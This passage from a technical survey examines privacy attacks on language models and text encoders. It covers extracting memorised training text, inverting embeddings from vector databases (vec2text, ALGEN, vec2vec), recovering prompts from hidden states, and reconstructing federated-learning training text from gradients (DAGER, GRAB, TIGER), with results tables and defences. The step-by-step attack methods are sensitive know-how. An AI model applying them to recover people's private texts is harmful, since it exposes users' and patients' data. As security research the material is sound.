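Larger models generally memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorisation rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time model size was multiplied by a given factor, although the rate differed greatly between model families. One possible reason is that larger models forget less. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that later training and weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters, caused less forgetting in larger models.

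Model size cannot explain all the differences in coverage, however. Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 are nearly the same size and were both trained on Books3, but at a p_z threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was more than three times as high. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 also covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for the slightly larger Qwen 2.5. The developers' choices about data and training must account for much of the difference.

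Extraction also depends on how much text the attacker already has. For *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1's coverage from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

### Why membership does not predict extraction

Texts that are easy to identify as members can still be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested this in their large LiRA study, using a model with 140 million parameters trained for a single pass. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members, 713 of which were members, and measured how likely the model was to continue each one correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest member to extract would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

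That number follows from the formula above if p_z is 0.00001. Hayes and colleagues give the negative log-probability as about 5, which matches only if the logarithm is base 10. With a natural logarithm, a value of 5 would give about 340 attempts, and the contrast with membership would be much weaker.

The two attacks can give different results because LiRA measures how much training on a text changes its score, whereas extraction depends only on how likely the finished model is to produce the text, whatever the reason. The table below shows three invented 50-token suffixes. To keep the arithmetic simple, every token in a suffix has the same probability.

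| Text | Token probability without training on it | Token probability after training on it | Chance of producing the suffix | Increase due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter, seen once | 0.300 | 0.307 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 3 times |
| Licence found in thousands of other documents | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | None |
| Private letter, repeated many times | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.61 | About 10²⁶ times |

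The increase for the first letter is realistic. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with OLMo, one appearance in training made each token about 2% more likely, which makes a 50-token passage about three times as likely. That gives a membership attack some evidence, but nobody could extract the letter. The licence is easy to extract, but a membership attack cannot tell whether one particular copy was in the training data, because the model would be the same without it. Only the repeated letter is vulnerable to both attacks.

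Generate-and-rank favours texts like the repeated letter, because sampling yields text the model is likely to produce and comparison with a second model filters out the licences.

Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference and extraction on one small model trained for a single pass over its data, so their results do not show that the two are unrelated in general. Repetition makes both attacks stronger, and many documents may be exposed to both in large models trained on heavily duplicated text.

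## Reconstructing text from embeddings

Unlike extraction, embedding inversion recovers text that someone passed through a finished encoder, whether or not the encoder ever trained on it.

The usual target is a vector database, which stores an embedding of each document. When a user types a question, the search tool embeds it with the same encoder and looks for the documents with the most similar embeddings. Many chatbots search this way for passages to base their answers on. A company can keep the documents on its own computers and send only the embeddings to the firm that hosts the database, assuming that the numbers reveal nothing. An attacker who steals the database or works for the host tries to turn the embeddings back into text. Training the encoder with differential privacy would not prevent this, because it protects only the encoder's training data.

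An embedding gives the attacker much more information than a class probability, from which model inversion recovers only something typical of the class. A search encoder has to distinguish between documents on the same subject, and its embeddings are large enough to do so. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 32-token text contains at most 32 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 479 bits of information, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 8 bits each can hold 6,144. An attacker who can query the encoder can also check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector.

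### Words, authors and membership

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the words of 100,000 book sentences from their embeddings. Their black-box attacker embeds other sentences with the same encoder and trains a network to predict from each embedding which words the sentence contains. On four encoders, the better version of this attack had an F1 score between 0.55 and 0.74. F1 combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of real words found. Training the attack on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score by less than 0.05.

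Full access to the encoder's parameters gave the attacker little advantage. A direct search for words whose embedding matched the target recovered almost nothing from BERT, a language model with many layers. When the attacker first estimated the corresponding vector in a lower layer, F1 rose to 0.50, still below the black-box attack's 0.60.

An attack that recovers only a list of words can't distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) instead trained a language model to write whole sentences from their embeddings. But when other researchers ran both attacks on a newer encoder, they recovered about half of the words and almost none of the word order.

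Song and Raghunathan also inferred who had written a sentence. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of analysing writing style. The encoders that revealed the most about authorship were trained contrastively on neighbouring sentences. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so this training probably gives each author's sentences similar embeddings.

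Their membership test used the same training task. It labelled two neighbouring sentences as members if their embeddings were unusually similar. Liu and Qu later adapted this idea to patches of an image. For a single pair, the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) stayed below 0.1. Averaging over a whole book raised it to at most 0.3, and only for books with rare words and an attacker who already knew the membership status of a tenth of the data. These encoders therefore leaked much more about the texts they processed than about their training data.

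### vec2text

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered complete texts with vec2text, an attack that corrects its own guesses.

1. Embed millions of public texts with the victim's encoder, and train a language model, the inverter, to write each text from its embedding.
2. Give the inverter the stolen embedding e and obtain a first guess.
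3. Embed the guess with the victim's encoder, which gives a second vector ê.
4. Give e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess to another language model, the corrector, which writes a new guess.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, up to 50 times.

In one example, the text was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had his name right but the wrong birth date and birthplace, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target embedding. The second guess had the right birth month and year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

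The attack depends on step 3. After 50 rounds, a corrector that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while one trained without this feedback recovered 4.2%. The attacker can improve the results by keeping several candidate texts in each round and discarding those whose embeddings are furthest from the target. The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly. GTR-base is an open encoder for text search, and ada-002 was OpenAI's standard encoder at the time.

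| Encoder | Text length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, so an inexact reconstruction can still reveal who the patient is.

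The training data was cheap to make. At 2023 prices, embedding five million texts of 70 tokens each with OpenAI's encoder cost $35.

### Longer texts and passwords

The attack works best on texts of the length it was trained for. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reran vec2text with the published models and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token texts from GTR-base. The only published model for ada-002 was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 8.1% of the 81-token texts exactly, but only 4.8% of texts cut to 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues had recovered 60.9% at 32 tokens with a model trained for that length. The new results were also well below the original ones on several collections unlike the training data.

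Seputis and Langerak then embedded leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. The attack recovered from ada-002 embeddings 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each password was embedded on its own, so recovering one from the middle of a long email would presumably be harder.

For documents of several hundred tokens, researchers have mostly measured similarity in meaning. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe clinical trials from the embeddings of their abstracts, which averaged 304 tokens. The embeddings of the reconstructed abstracts had an average similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.77 for a version of vec2text trained further on the same kind of abstract. Such a score indicates that the reconstruction is about the right kind of trial, but not whether the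 doses or patient numbers are correct. Vec2text's first guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.85 (with a different encoder) despite giving the wrong birthplace.

### Inversion with few leaked pairs

vec2text needs a separate inverter and corrector for each encoder, plus live queries during the attack. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced this to a small number of pairs, each consisting of a text and the victim's embedding of it. The attacker first trains a generator to write texts from the embeddings of their own encoder, using public data. They then embed the leaked texts with that encoder and find the matrix W that best converts the victim's vectors into their own:

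$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert a_i - v_i W \rVert^2$$

Here v_i is the victim's embedding of leaked text i, a_i is the attacker's embedding of the same text, and b is the number of pairs. To invert a stolen vector x, the attacker computes xW and gives it to the generator.

Chen and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. With 1,000 pairs, the attack scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. The generator scored 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, which is roughly the highest score this method can reach. With the same 1,000 pairs, vec2text never exceeded 18.

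They also describe a single pair as enough for a partly successful attack, with a score of about 10. This is hard to accept. With one pair (v, a), the smallest matrix that fits gives

$$xW = \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, a$$

Every stolen vector then becomes a multiple of the same vector, so the generator receives almost no information about the individual text. Random vectors scored 7. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20, which is better evidence of a leak.

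Even with 1,000 pairs, the attack often recovered the form of a sentence but not its details. For example, it reconstructed an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo, Mexico, as one for flights from Las Vegas. Several of the published examples are stock phrases from travel and software websites, and the generator had trained on text from the same web collection. When Chen and colleagues attacked search passages with this generator, the score for ada-002 fell to 19.

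### Inversion without leaked pairs

An attacker who can query the encoder does not need leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, because each query produces such a pair. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that uses this access and does not require training a model for each encoder. A general language model proposes texts, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. It recovers the main content, but not necessarily the wording.

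Zero2Text (Kim et al., 2026) also relies on live queries. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes it as using a language model to write candidate sentences and repeatedly updating a linear map between the attacker's embedding space and the victim's. The map lets the attacker score candidates with their own encoder. Zero2Text makes its pairs during the attack, whereas ALGEN needs them beforehand.

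vec2vec removes both requirements. Jha, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), based on the idea that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. The attacker has a large set of vectors from an unknown encoder and embeds unrelated texts with an encoder of their own. Training then learns to translate between the two spaces. It rewards translated vectors that are indistinguishable from real ones, that return to their starting point when translated back, and that keep their distances from one another. The attacker can run an existing inversion attack on the translated vectors. Jha and colleagues recovered some of the content of private emails this way, though the reconstructions were far from exact.

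| Attack | Leaked pairs | Queries to the victim's encoder | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | None | Millions for training, more for each text | An inverter and a corrector for each encoder |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | About 8,000 | None | A substitute for the victim's encoder |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 | None | One generator, reusable for any encoder |
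| Zhang and colleagues | None | Many for each text | A general language model |
| Zero2Text | None | Many for each text | A general language model and another encoder |
| vec2vec | None | None | Many of the victim's vectors, and another encoder |

The attack in the second row, from *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), trains the substitute encoder on the leaked pairs so that the attacker never has to query the real one.

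The six reconstruction attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compare all require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. They state that this is true of all reconstruction attacks, but vec2vec, which they leave out, requires neither. ALGEN needs both leaked vectors and the matching texts, though they list it as needing only the vectors. The attacker cannot compute a_i without the texts.

### Identifying the encoder

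Attacks that query the victim's encoder work only if the attacker knows which encoder it is. Raelijohn and colleagues showed how to identify the encoder behind a search tool that hides both the encoder and its vectors. Their attack assumes that the tool searches public documents and shows the user which ones it found. The attacker sends the tool a query, runs the same query on a copy of the documents with each candidate encoder, and rules out any candidate that returns a different set of documents.

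The study tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 passages. When the tool returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions could each tell all 13 encoders apart. Strings of random letters worked more often, with all 11 of those tested succeeding. The attack can identify the wrong encoder if the real one is not among the candidates.

This attack does not reconstruct any text. The attacker still has to obtain the embeddings, most likely those of other users' questions, because the documents in this setting are already public.

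A search tool can resist the attack by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the query. A minimum of 0.5 stopped all the random strings but left 580 of the ordinary questions effective. A minimum of 0.75 left eight of them effective, but with GTR-base it also reduced the share of relevant documents found among the top 1,000 from 98% to 77%.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

Most of vec2text's best-known results come from encoders that are now several years old. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the attack on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and stray spaces.

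| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health instructions were requests that people had typed to a chatbot or similar system, not medical records, and were selected by keywords such as "symptom". Many such requests follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of …", which a language model can partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much the attack could recover without the embedding. But guessing alone cannot explain the results, because the same attack recovered three times as many health instructions from text-embedding-3-small as from GTR-base.

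The ranking of the encoders is less certain. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and the inverter for text-embedding-3-small was trained for 136,772 steps, compared with 34,194 for GTR-base. Some of the difference between encoders may therefore come from the attack's training.

A text of 60 to 80 characters is a short sentence, perhaps 15 to 20 tokens. Passages in a vector database are often much longer, but their embeddings have the same number of values. In the 2023 results for ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% to 8.0% when the length rose from about 32 to 81 tokens. A similar fall here would leave very few exact matches, but this experiment doesn't show whether the newer encoders behave the same way. For short texts, the figures probably understate the risk, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept a single candidate in each round.

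### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in the input. A service that runs part of the model on the user's device sends hidden states to its server instead of the text. Text is much easier to reconstruct from these hidden states than from a single embedding of a whole passage. Systems that train a model jointly send gradients, which can also reveal text.

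Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. Their attacker has a full copy of the model. GPT-2's hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can recover the text one token at a time.

1. Start with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token, after the tokens already recovered.
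2. Adjust the vector in small steps until the model's hidden state at that position is close to the stolen one.
3. Find the real tokens whose vectors are nearest, and run the model on each until one reproduces the stolen hidden state.
4. Add that token to the recovered text and move to the next position.

Recovering a prompt one token at a time makes the search far smaller. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so an attacker would need at most about 500,000 trials to recover a ten-token prompt this way, compared with 50,257¹⁰ trials to test every possible prompt.

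With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustments and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. Part of the gain comes from trial and error, since 10,000 candidates are a fifth of the vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski compared the attack with an earlier method, SIPIT, which tests a real token after every adjustment. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in the comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

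With the newer attack, an attacker can tell whether a recovery is correct, and where it first went wrong, without knowing the original text. After choosing a token, the attacker compares the hidden state it produces with the stolen one. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts but jumped after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the errors for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. vec2text allows a weaker check, because a guess with a similarity of 0.99 can still contain errors.

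Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that names and technical terms are easier to recover than common words, because words such as "the" and "of" dominated the failures. But they counted failures without dividing by how often each word occurred, so common words would top the list even if every word were equally hard to recover.

### Noise and search quality

The simplest defence adds random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues drew the noise for each coordinate from a normal distribution with standard deviation λ and tested GTR-base on a range of search tasks. In the table, search quality is nDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are ideal. BLEU scores the reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with the original.

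| λ | Search quality | BLEU of vec2text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, the noise nearly stopped vec2text and reduced search quality by only 2%. If embeddings have length 1, this noise changes a document's similarity to a given query by about λ, or 0.01, which rarely changes the order of the results. But the noise is added to all 768 coordinates, so the whole vector moves by about λ√768, or 0.28. The correct text then has a similarity of only about 0.96 to the stolen vector, so the corrector has the wrong target. At λ = 0.1, similarities change enough to ruin the search too.

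Morris and colleagues did not train vec2text on noisy embeddings, though doing so might make it more resistant to noise. Noise at λ = 0.01 lowered ALGEN's Rouge-L only from 38 to 36 on ada-002 embeddings of short sentences.

Chen and colleagues' results are more favourable to the defences than their conclusion that none they tried stops ALGEN while keeping the embeddings useful. With λ = 0.05, the attack's score on ada-002 embeddings of tweets fell from 17.1 to 7.4, close to the 5.0 for random vectors, while a classifier judged the tweets' sentiment as accurately as before. Local differential privacy adds noise to each embedding according to a formal privacy guarantee. In one test on film reviews, it reduced the attack's score to the level of random vectors, while a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 84.5%.

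Neither result shows that the embeddings would still work for search, because a search tool has to compare individual vectors, whereas a classifier can average out noise over thousands of training examples. The noisy vectors must also still contain information about the text for the classifier to work, so an attacker with many more than 1,000 pairs might recover some of it.

Rounding is simpler than adding noise. Seputis and Langerak rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, which left search quality almost unchanged on five collections. On one of them, vec2text's BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, and on another only from 35.9 to 27.3. The larger drop is surprising because rounding would add an error of only about 0.001 per coordinate even if the largest coordinate were 0.5, and random noise of that size had barely affected the attack. The rounded vectors may have reached vec2text on a different scale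 from the one it was trained on, in which case an attacker could convert them back to the original scale.

A database owner could also shuffle the coordinates of every embedding in the same secret order. Search would work as before, because shuffling two vectors in the same way leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. vec2text would probably fail if the attacker could query only the unshuffled encoder, but an attacker with leaked pairs can learn the order from them. In Chen and colleagues' test, ALGEN's score on ada-002 fell only from 38 to 34, because its matrix W can also undo a shuffle.

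## Reconstructing training text from shared gradients

Gradient inversion happens during training, earlier than embedding inversion, and recovers the records a participant is training on. It can happen in federated learning, where several parties, called clients, train a model together without pooling their data. A group of hospitals might do this with patient notes. In the simplest version, a central server coordinates the training in rounds of four steps each.

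1. The server sends the model's current parameters θ to every client.
2. Each client computes the gradient g, or parameter change, from the loss on a batch of its own records.
3. The clients send their gradients to the server, but not their records.
4. The server averages the gradients of the m clients and updates the model, with a learning rate α:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i$$

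In this version of federated learning, the server receives each client's gradient separately, although it needs only the average. Including a document once in the training data barely changes how the finished language model processes it, whereas a client's gradient may come from only a handful of sentences.

The usual attacker is the server or someone who intercepts the traffic. An honest-but-curious server follows the procedure and only studies what it receives. A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the gradients reveal more, but a client who inspects the model may notice. The attacks described in detail below assume an honest-but-curious server that knows all the model's parameters and sees one client's update.

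### Matching gradients

Gradients leak information about the input because each weight's gradient is an input value multiplied by an error signal that comes back from the loss. Suppose a layer multiplies two pixel values, 0.2 and 0.8, by two weights and adds the results. If the error signal is 3, the gradients are 0.6 and 2.4, and their ratio reveals the ratio of the pixels.

Deeper networks and larger batches mix these products together. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han therefore searched for the input instead of solving for it, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Their attack starts from a random image x′ and label y′, computes the gradient these would produce, and adjusts both in small steps to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent:

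$$\min_{x',\,y'} \ \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

The search suits images because a pixel can change by any small amount, and a person won't notice if a pixel is slightly wrong.

Text is harder than images to reconstruct from shared gradients, as Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*. As in attacks on text classifiers, the attacker can adjust the tokens' vectors but must then replace each vector with that of the nearest real token. If two tokens' vectors lie 0.5 apart, an error of 0.3 from the correct one towards the other selects the wrong token.

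The attacker must also recover the word order. Many models mark order by adding a position vector to each token's vector, but the token's own vector dominates the sum, so swapping two words changes the gradient only a little. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an attack called TAG reconstructed "mary is shorter than five feet" as "feet than .eth mary is shorter".

TAG (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the method of Zhu, Liu and Han but adds the absolute differences between the two gradients to the distance. LAMP (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) alternates between adjusting the vectors and trying new word orders and uses a separate language model to favour fluent text. Both assume the attacker knows the label and length of every text in the batch.

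These repairs helped mainly with single sentences. In later tests on GPT-2 with sentences of four to nine words, LAMP scored 73.3 on Rouge-1 for one sentence and 8.9 for a batch of eight. Rouge-1 measures how many words two texts share, regardless of order, and is 100 if they share them all.

### Testing each token against the gradient

Those tests come from *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024), which exploits the fact that text is discrete. Because a token must be one of perhaps 50,000 vocabulary entries, whereas a pixel can take any value, an attacker who can check a single token can check every entry in the vocabulary.

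The check uses the model's first attention layer, which multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W to produce a "query". Let the batch contain b tokens in total, each with a vector of d numbers, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Z. The queries are then Q = ZW. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Q, the chain rule gives the gradient for W:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top} G, \qquad \text{so column } k \text{ is } \ \sum_{t=1}^{b} G_{tk}\, z_t$$

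Every column is a weighted sum of the same b token vectors, z₁ to z_b, so it lies in the space they span. Petrov and colleagues proved that the columns span exactly that space if b is smaller than d and G has rank b (no token's row of weights is a combination of the other tokens' rows). A random vector has zero probability of lying in that space.

For example, suppose each token's vector has three numbers and the batch holds two tokens, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The attacker sees only the gradient, whose columns might be (2, 1, 3), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 3, 3). In each column, the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in both true tokens. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) doesn't fit this pattern, so it cannot have been in the batch.

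Computers round numbers, so DAGER measures how far a candidate v lies from the space. If P projects vectors onto the space, the distance is

$$\mathrm{dist}(v) = \lVert v - Pv \rVert$$

and the token passes if this is below 0.00001.

The smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers. If a client's batch contains 100 tokens, the columns of the gradient lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector has on average 100/768, or 13%, of its squared length inside that subspace, so a random vector of length 1 lies about √0.87 ≈ 0.93 away from it. The vector for a token in the batch lies at distance zero, apart from rounding. With 700 tokens, a random vector still lies about 0.30 away. With 768 or more, the columns can span all 768 dimensions, and then every entry in the vocabulary passes the test.

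Real token vectors resemble one another more than random ones do, so some wrong tokens also pass the check. For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the check cut the candidates for the first word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300.

### Recovering the order

DAGER then applies the same check to the second attention layer, whose inputs depend on combinations of tokens. In GPT-2 and Llama, later tokens don't affect earlier vectors, so the attacker can build sentences one token at a time, as in the attack on hidden states:

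1. Run each candidate first token through the first layer, and keep those whose resulting vectors pass the second layer's check.
2. Extend each surviving sentence with every candidate for the next position, and check again.
3. Stop when no extension passes.

In the batch of 32 sentences, the second check left exactly the 32 true first tokens. If 32 candidates remain at each position, the attacker needs only about 1,000 checks to extend all the sentences by one token.

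This shortcut doesn't work on BERT because each token's vector depends on the whole sentence. The attacker has to check complete sentences, and a 20-token sentence with eight candidates at each position has 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations. DAGER tries at most 10 million of them. It recovered single sentences perfectly, but for eight sentences from film reviews its Rouge-1 was only 37.1.

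The next table gives Rouge-1 for larger batches on the other models. The short sentences have 4 to 9 words and the review sentences have 10 to 27.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Text | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | Short sentences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | Review sentences | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 4,096 | Short sentences | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
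| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 4,096 | Review sentences | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The failures are consistent with the token limit. Sixty-four review sentences exceed the limit of 768 tokens, while 128 fit within Llama 2's limit of 4,096. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so the attack can recover larger batches from them, but it is slow. On Llama 2, the 100 batches of 128 review sentences took 523 hours, or more than five hours each.

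Many federated systems reduce communication by letting each client train for several steps and send only the total change in its parameters. This gave little protection against DAGER, because the vectors entering the first layer hardly change during those steps, so the sum of the gradients still lies in nearly the same space. When a client trained GPT-2 for ten passes over 16 review sentences, DAGER's Rouge-1 was 95.4. A higher learning rate, which moves the parameters further, lowered it to 84.2.

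Petrov and colleagues also report a score of about 95 when the client uses LoRA. In that case, the batch must have fewer tokens than LoRA's rank, which is the width of the small matrices it adds. Their test used four sentences and a rank of 256. At a rank of 8, a common default, the same check would work only for batches of seven tokens or fewer.

### Dropout and frozen embeddings

Laboratory tests often leave out features of ordinary training that interfere with the attacks. One is dropout, whose randomness gives the same text a different gradient each time. Another is freezing the table of token vectors, so that the client sends no gradient for it. If the client trains this table, only the rows for tokens in the batch need to change, so the non-zero rows of its gradient can directly reveal the client's words.

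Feng and colleagues designed their attack, GRAB, for training with dropout on and the table frozen. It returns to gradient matching but treats the dropout pattern Ψ as another unknown, and adjusts it together with the dummy text:

$$\min_{x',\,\Psi} \ D\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\Psi}(x'),\ g\big)$$

D is the distance that TAG uses. After each round of adjustments, GRAB reorders the recovered tokens with a search that keeps the four best orders at every position. The search can also place the padding token, which lets GRAB find where shorter texts end.

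For single short sentences on BERT, LAMP's Rouge-1 was 75.9 under these conditions. GRAB scored 76.9 without learning the dropout pattern and 87.7 with it, so learning the pattern accounts for nearly all of its lead over LAMP in recovering words. The paper's headline recovery rate of 92.9% comes from tests with dropout off. GRAB doesn't need the labels or each text's length, but it assumes that the attacker knows the longest length in the batch. In this setting, it scored 71.0 for eight sentences and 53.8 for 32. DAGER scored 67.8 for eight similar sentences on BERT without dropout, so gradient matching remains competitive on this type of model.

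Dropout should also disrupt DAGER if the model applies it to the token vectors before the first attention layer, because the vectors in the gradient would no longer match any the attacker can compute from the vocabulary.

### Batches of long texts

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets batches of long documents, where the number of tokens approaches the length of the vectors. Its attack never relies on a single pass-or-fail check.

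1. Score every token by how well it fits the gradient of each attention head (attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel), and keep a pool of 960 to 3,200 tokens.
2. Build many candidate sentences from the pool, guided by the second layer's gradient and by how fluent the text is.
3. Compute the gradient that each candidate sentence would produce alone, and find a small set S of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one:

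$$g \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, g_i$$

The attack chooses the candidate that best matches the observed gradient, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remaining gradient until it has one sentence for each text in the batch. When Li and Li removed parts of the attack one at a time, removing this last stage reduced its performance the most.

The next table shows Rouge-1 for film reviews, cut to at most 512 tokens, on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

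| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 |

Li and Li give a stricter score for 16 reviews, on which SOMP reached 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. They call this score Rouge-L, but elsewhere they list most of the matching values for smaller batches as Rouge-2. They report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

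Some of the comparisons are doubtful. DAGER reportedly scored 68.2 on GPT-2 for eight reviews. Eight reviews fit within GPT-2's 768 dimensions only if they average fewer than 96 tokens, and reviews in this collection are typically a couple of hundred words long. DAGER should therefore have failed almost completely, as it did in Petrov and colleagues' own tests. Also, the four Rouge-1 scores that Li and Li list for GRAB on GPT-2 with short sentences are identical to scores that Feng and colleagues published for BERT, so they are not evidence of how GRAB performs on GPT-2.

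SOMP's token scores also lack a proof comparable to DAGER's. Each GPT-2 head covers only 64 dimensions, so a text of 64 tokens could fill a head's space and make the tokens' scores hard to tell apart. That would fit the finding that the last stage matters most.

### Noisy and rounded gradients

DAGER's check needs precise gradients. Random noise gives the gradient matrix full rank, so strictly speaking every token passes. The attacker can discard all but the strongest directions, but the noise tilts these slightly, so even the true tokens miss a threshold of 0.00001.

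Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the threshold with a gradual search. Their attack starts from a random vector for an unknown token and moves it in small steps to reduce its total distance from the spaces that the gradients of the first 15 layers reveal:

$$\ell = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \left\lVert \hat{z}_l - P_l\, \hat{z}_l \right\rVert^2$$

Here ẑ_l is the resulting vector at layer l, rescaled to length 1, and P_l projects onto that layer's space. Evidence that is too weak in any single layer can add up across 15 layers. The attack repeats the search from 500 starting points, keeps the best result, and only then looks for the nearest real token.

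Kalikman and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the gradient. Each cell gives DAGER's Rouge-1 score, then TIGER's.

| σ | 1 passage | 2 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 98.8 | 92.2 / 98.9 | 85.8 / 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 / 97.4 | 0 / 89.8 | 0 / 83.9 |
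| 0.0001 | 0 / 94.1 | 0 / 49.6 | 0 / 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 / 71.1 | 0 / 38.1 | 0 / 19.4 |

At the highest noise level, only the attack on a single passage recovered most of the text. Scores near 20 may be weak evidence of recovery, because even unrelated passages share common words such as "the".

DAGER's scores of zero may exaggerate the difference, because Kalikman and colleagues kept its first-layer threshold at 0.00001 rather than using the version Petrov and colleagues had outlined for noisy gradients, which averages distances over several layers. The two papers' results on rounding also seem to conflict. Kalikman and colleagues found that DAGER recovered nothing from gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, while TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. Petrov and colleagues had reported DAGER scores above 99 on Llama models at 16-bit precision. They may have used the other common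 16-bit format, which rounds less coarsely, or rounded the model but not the gradients.

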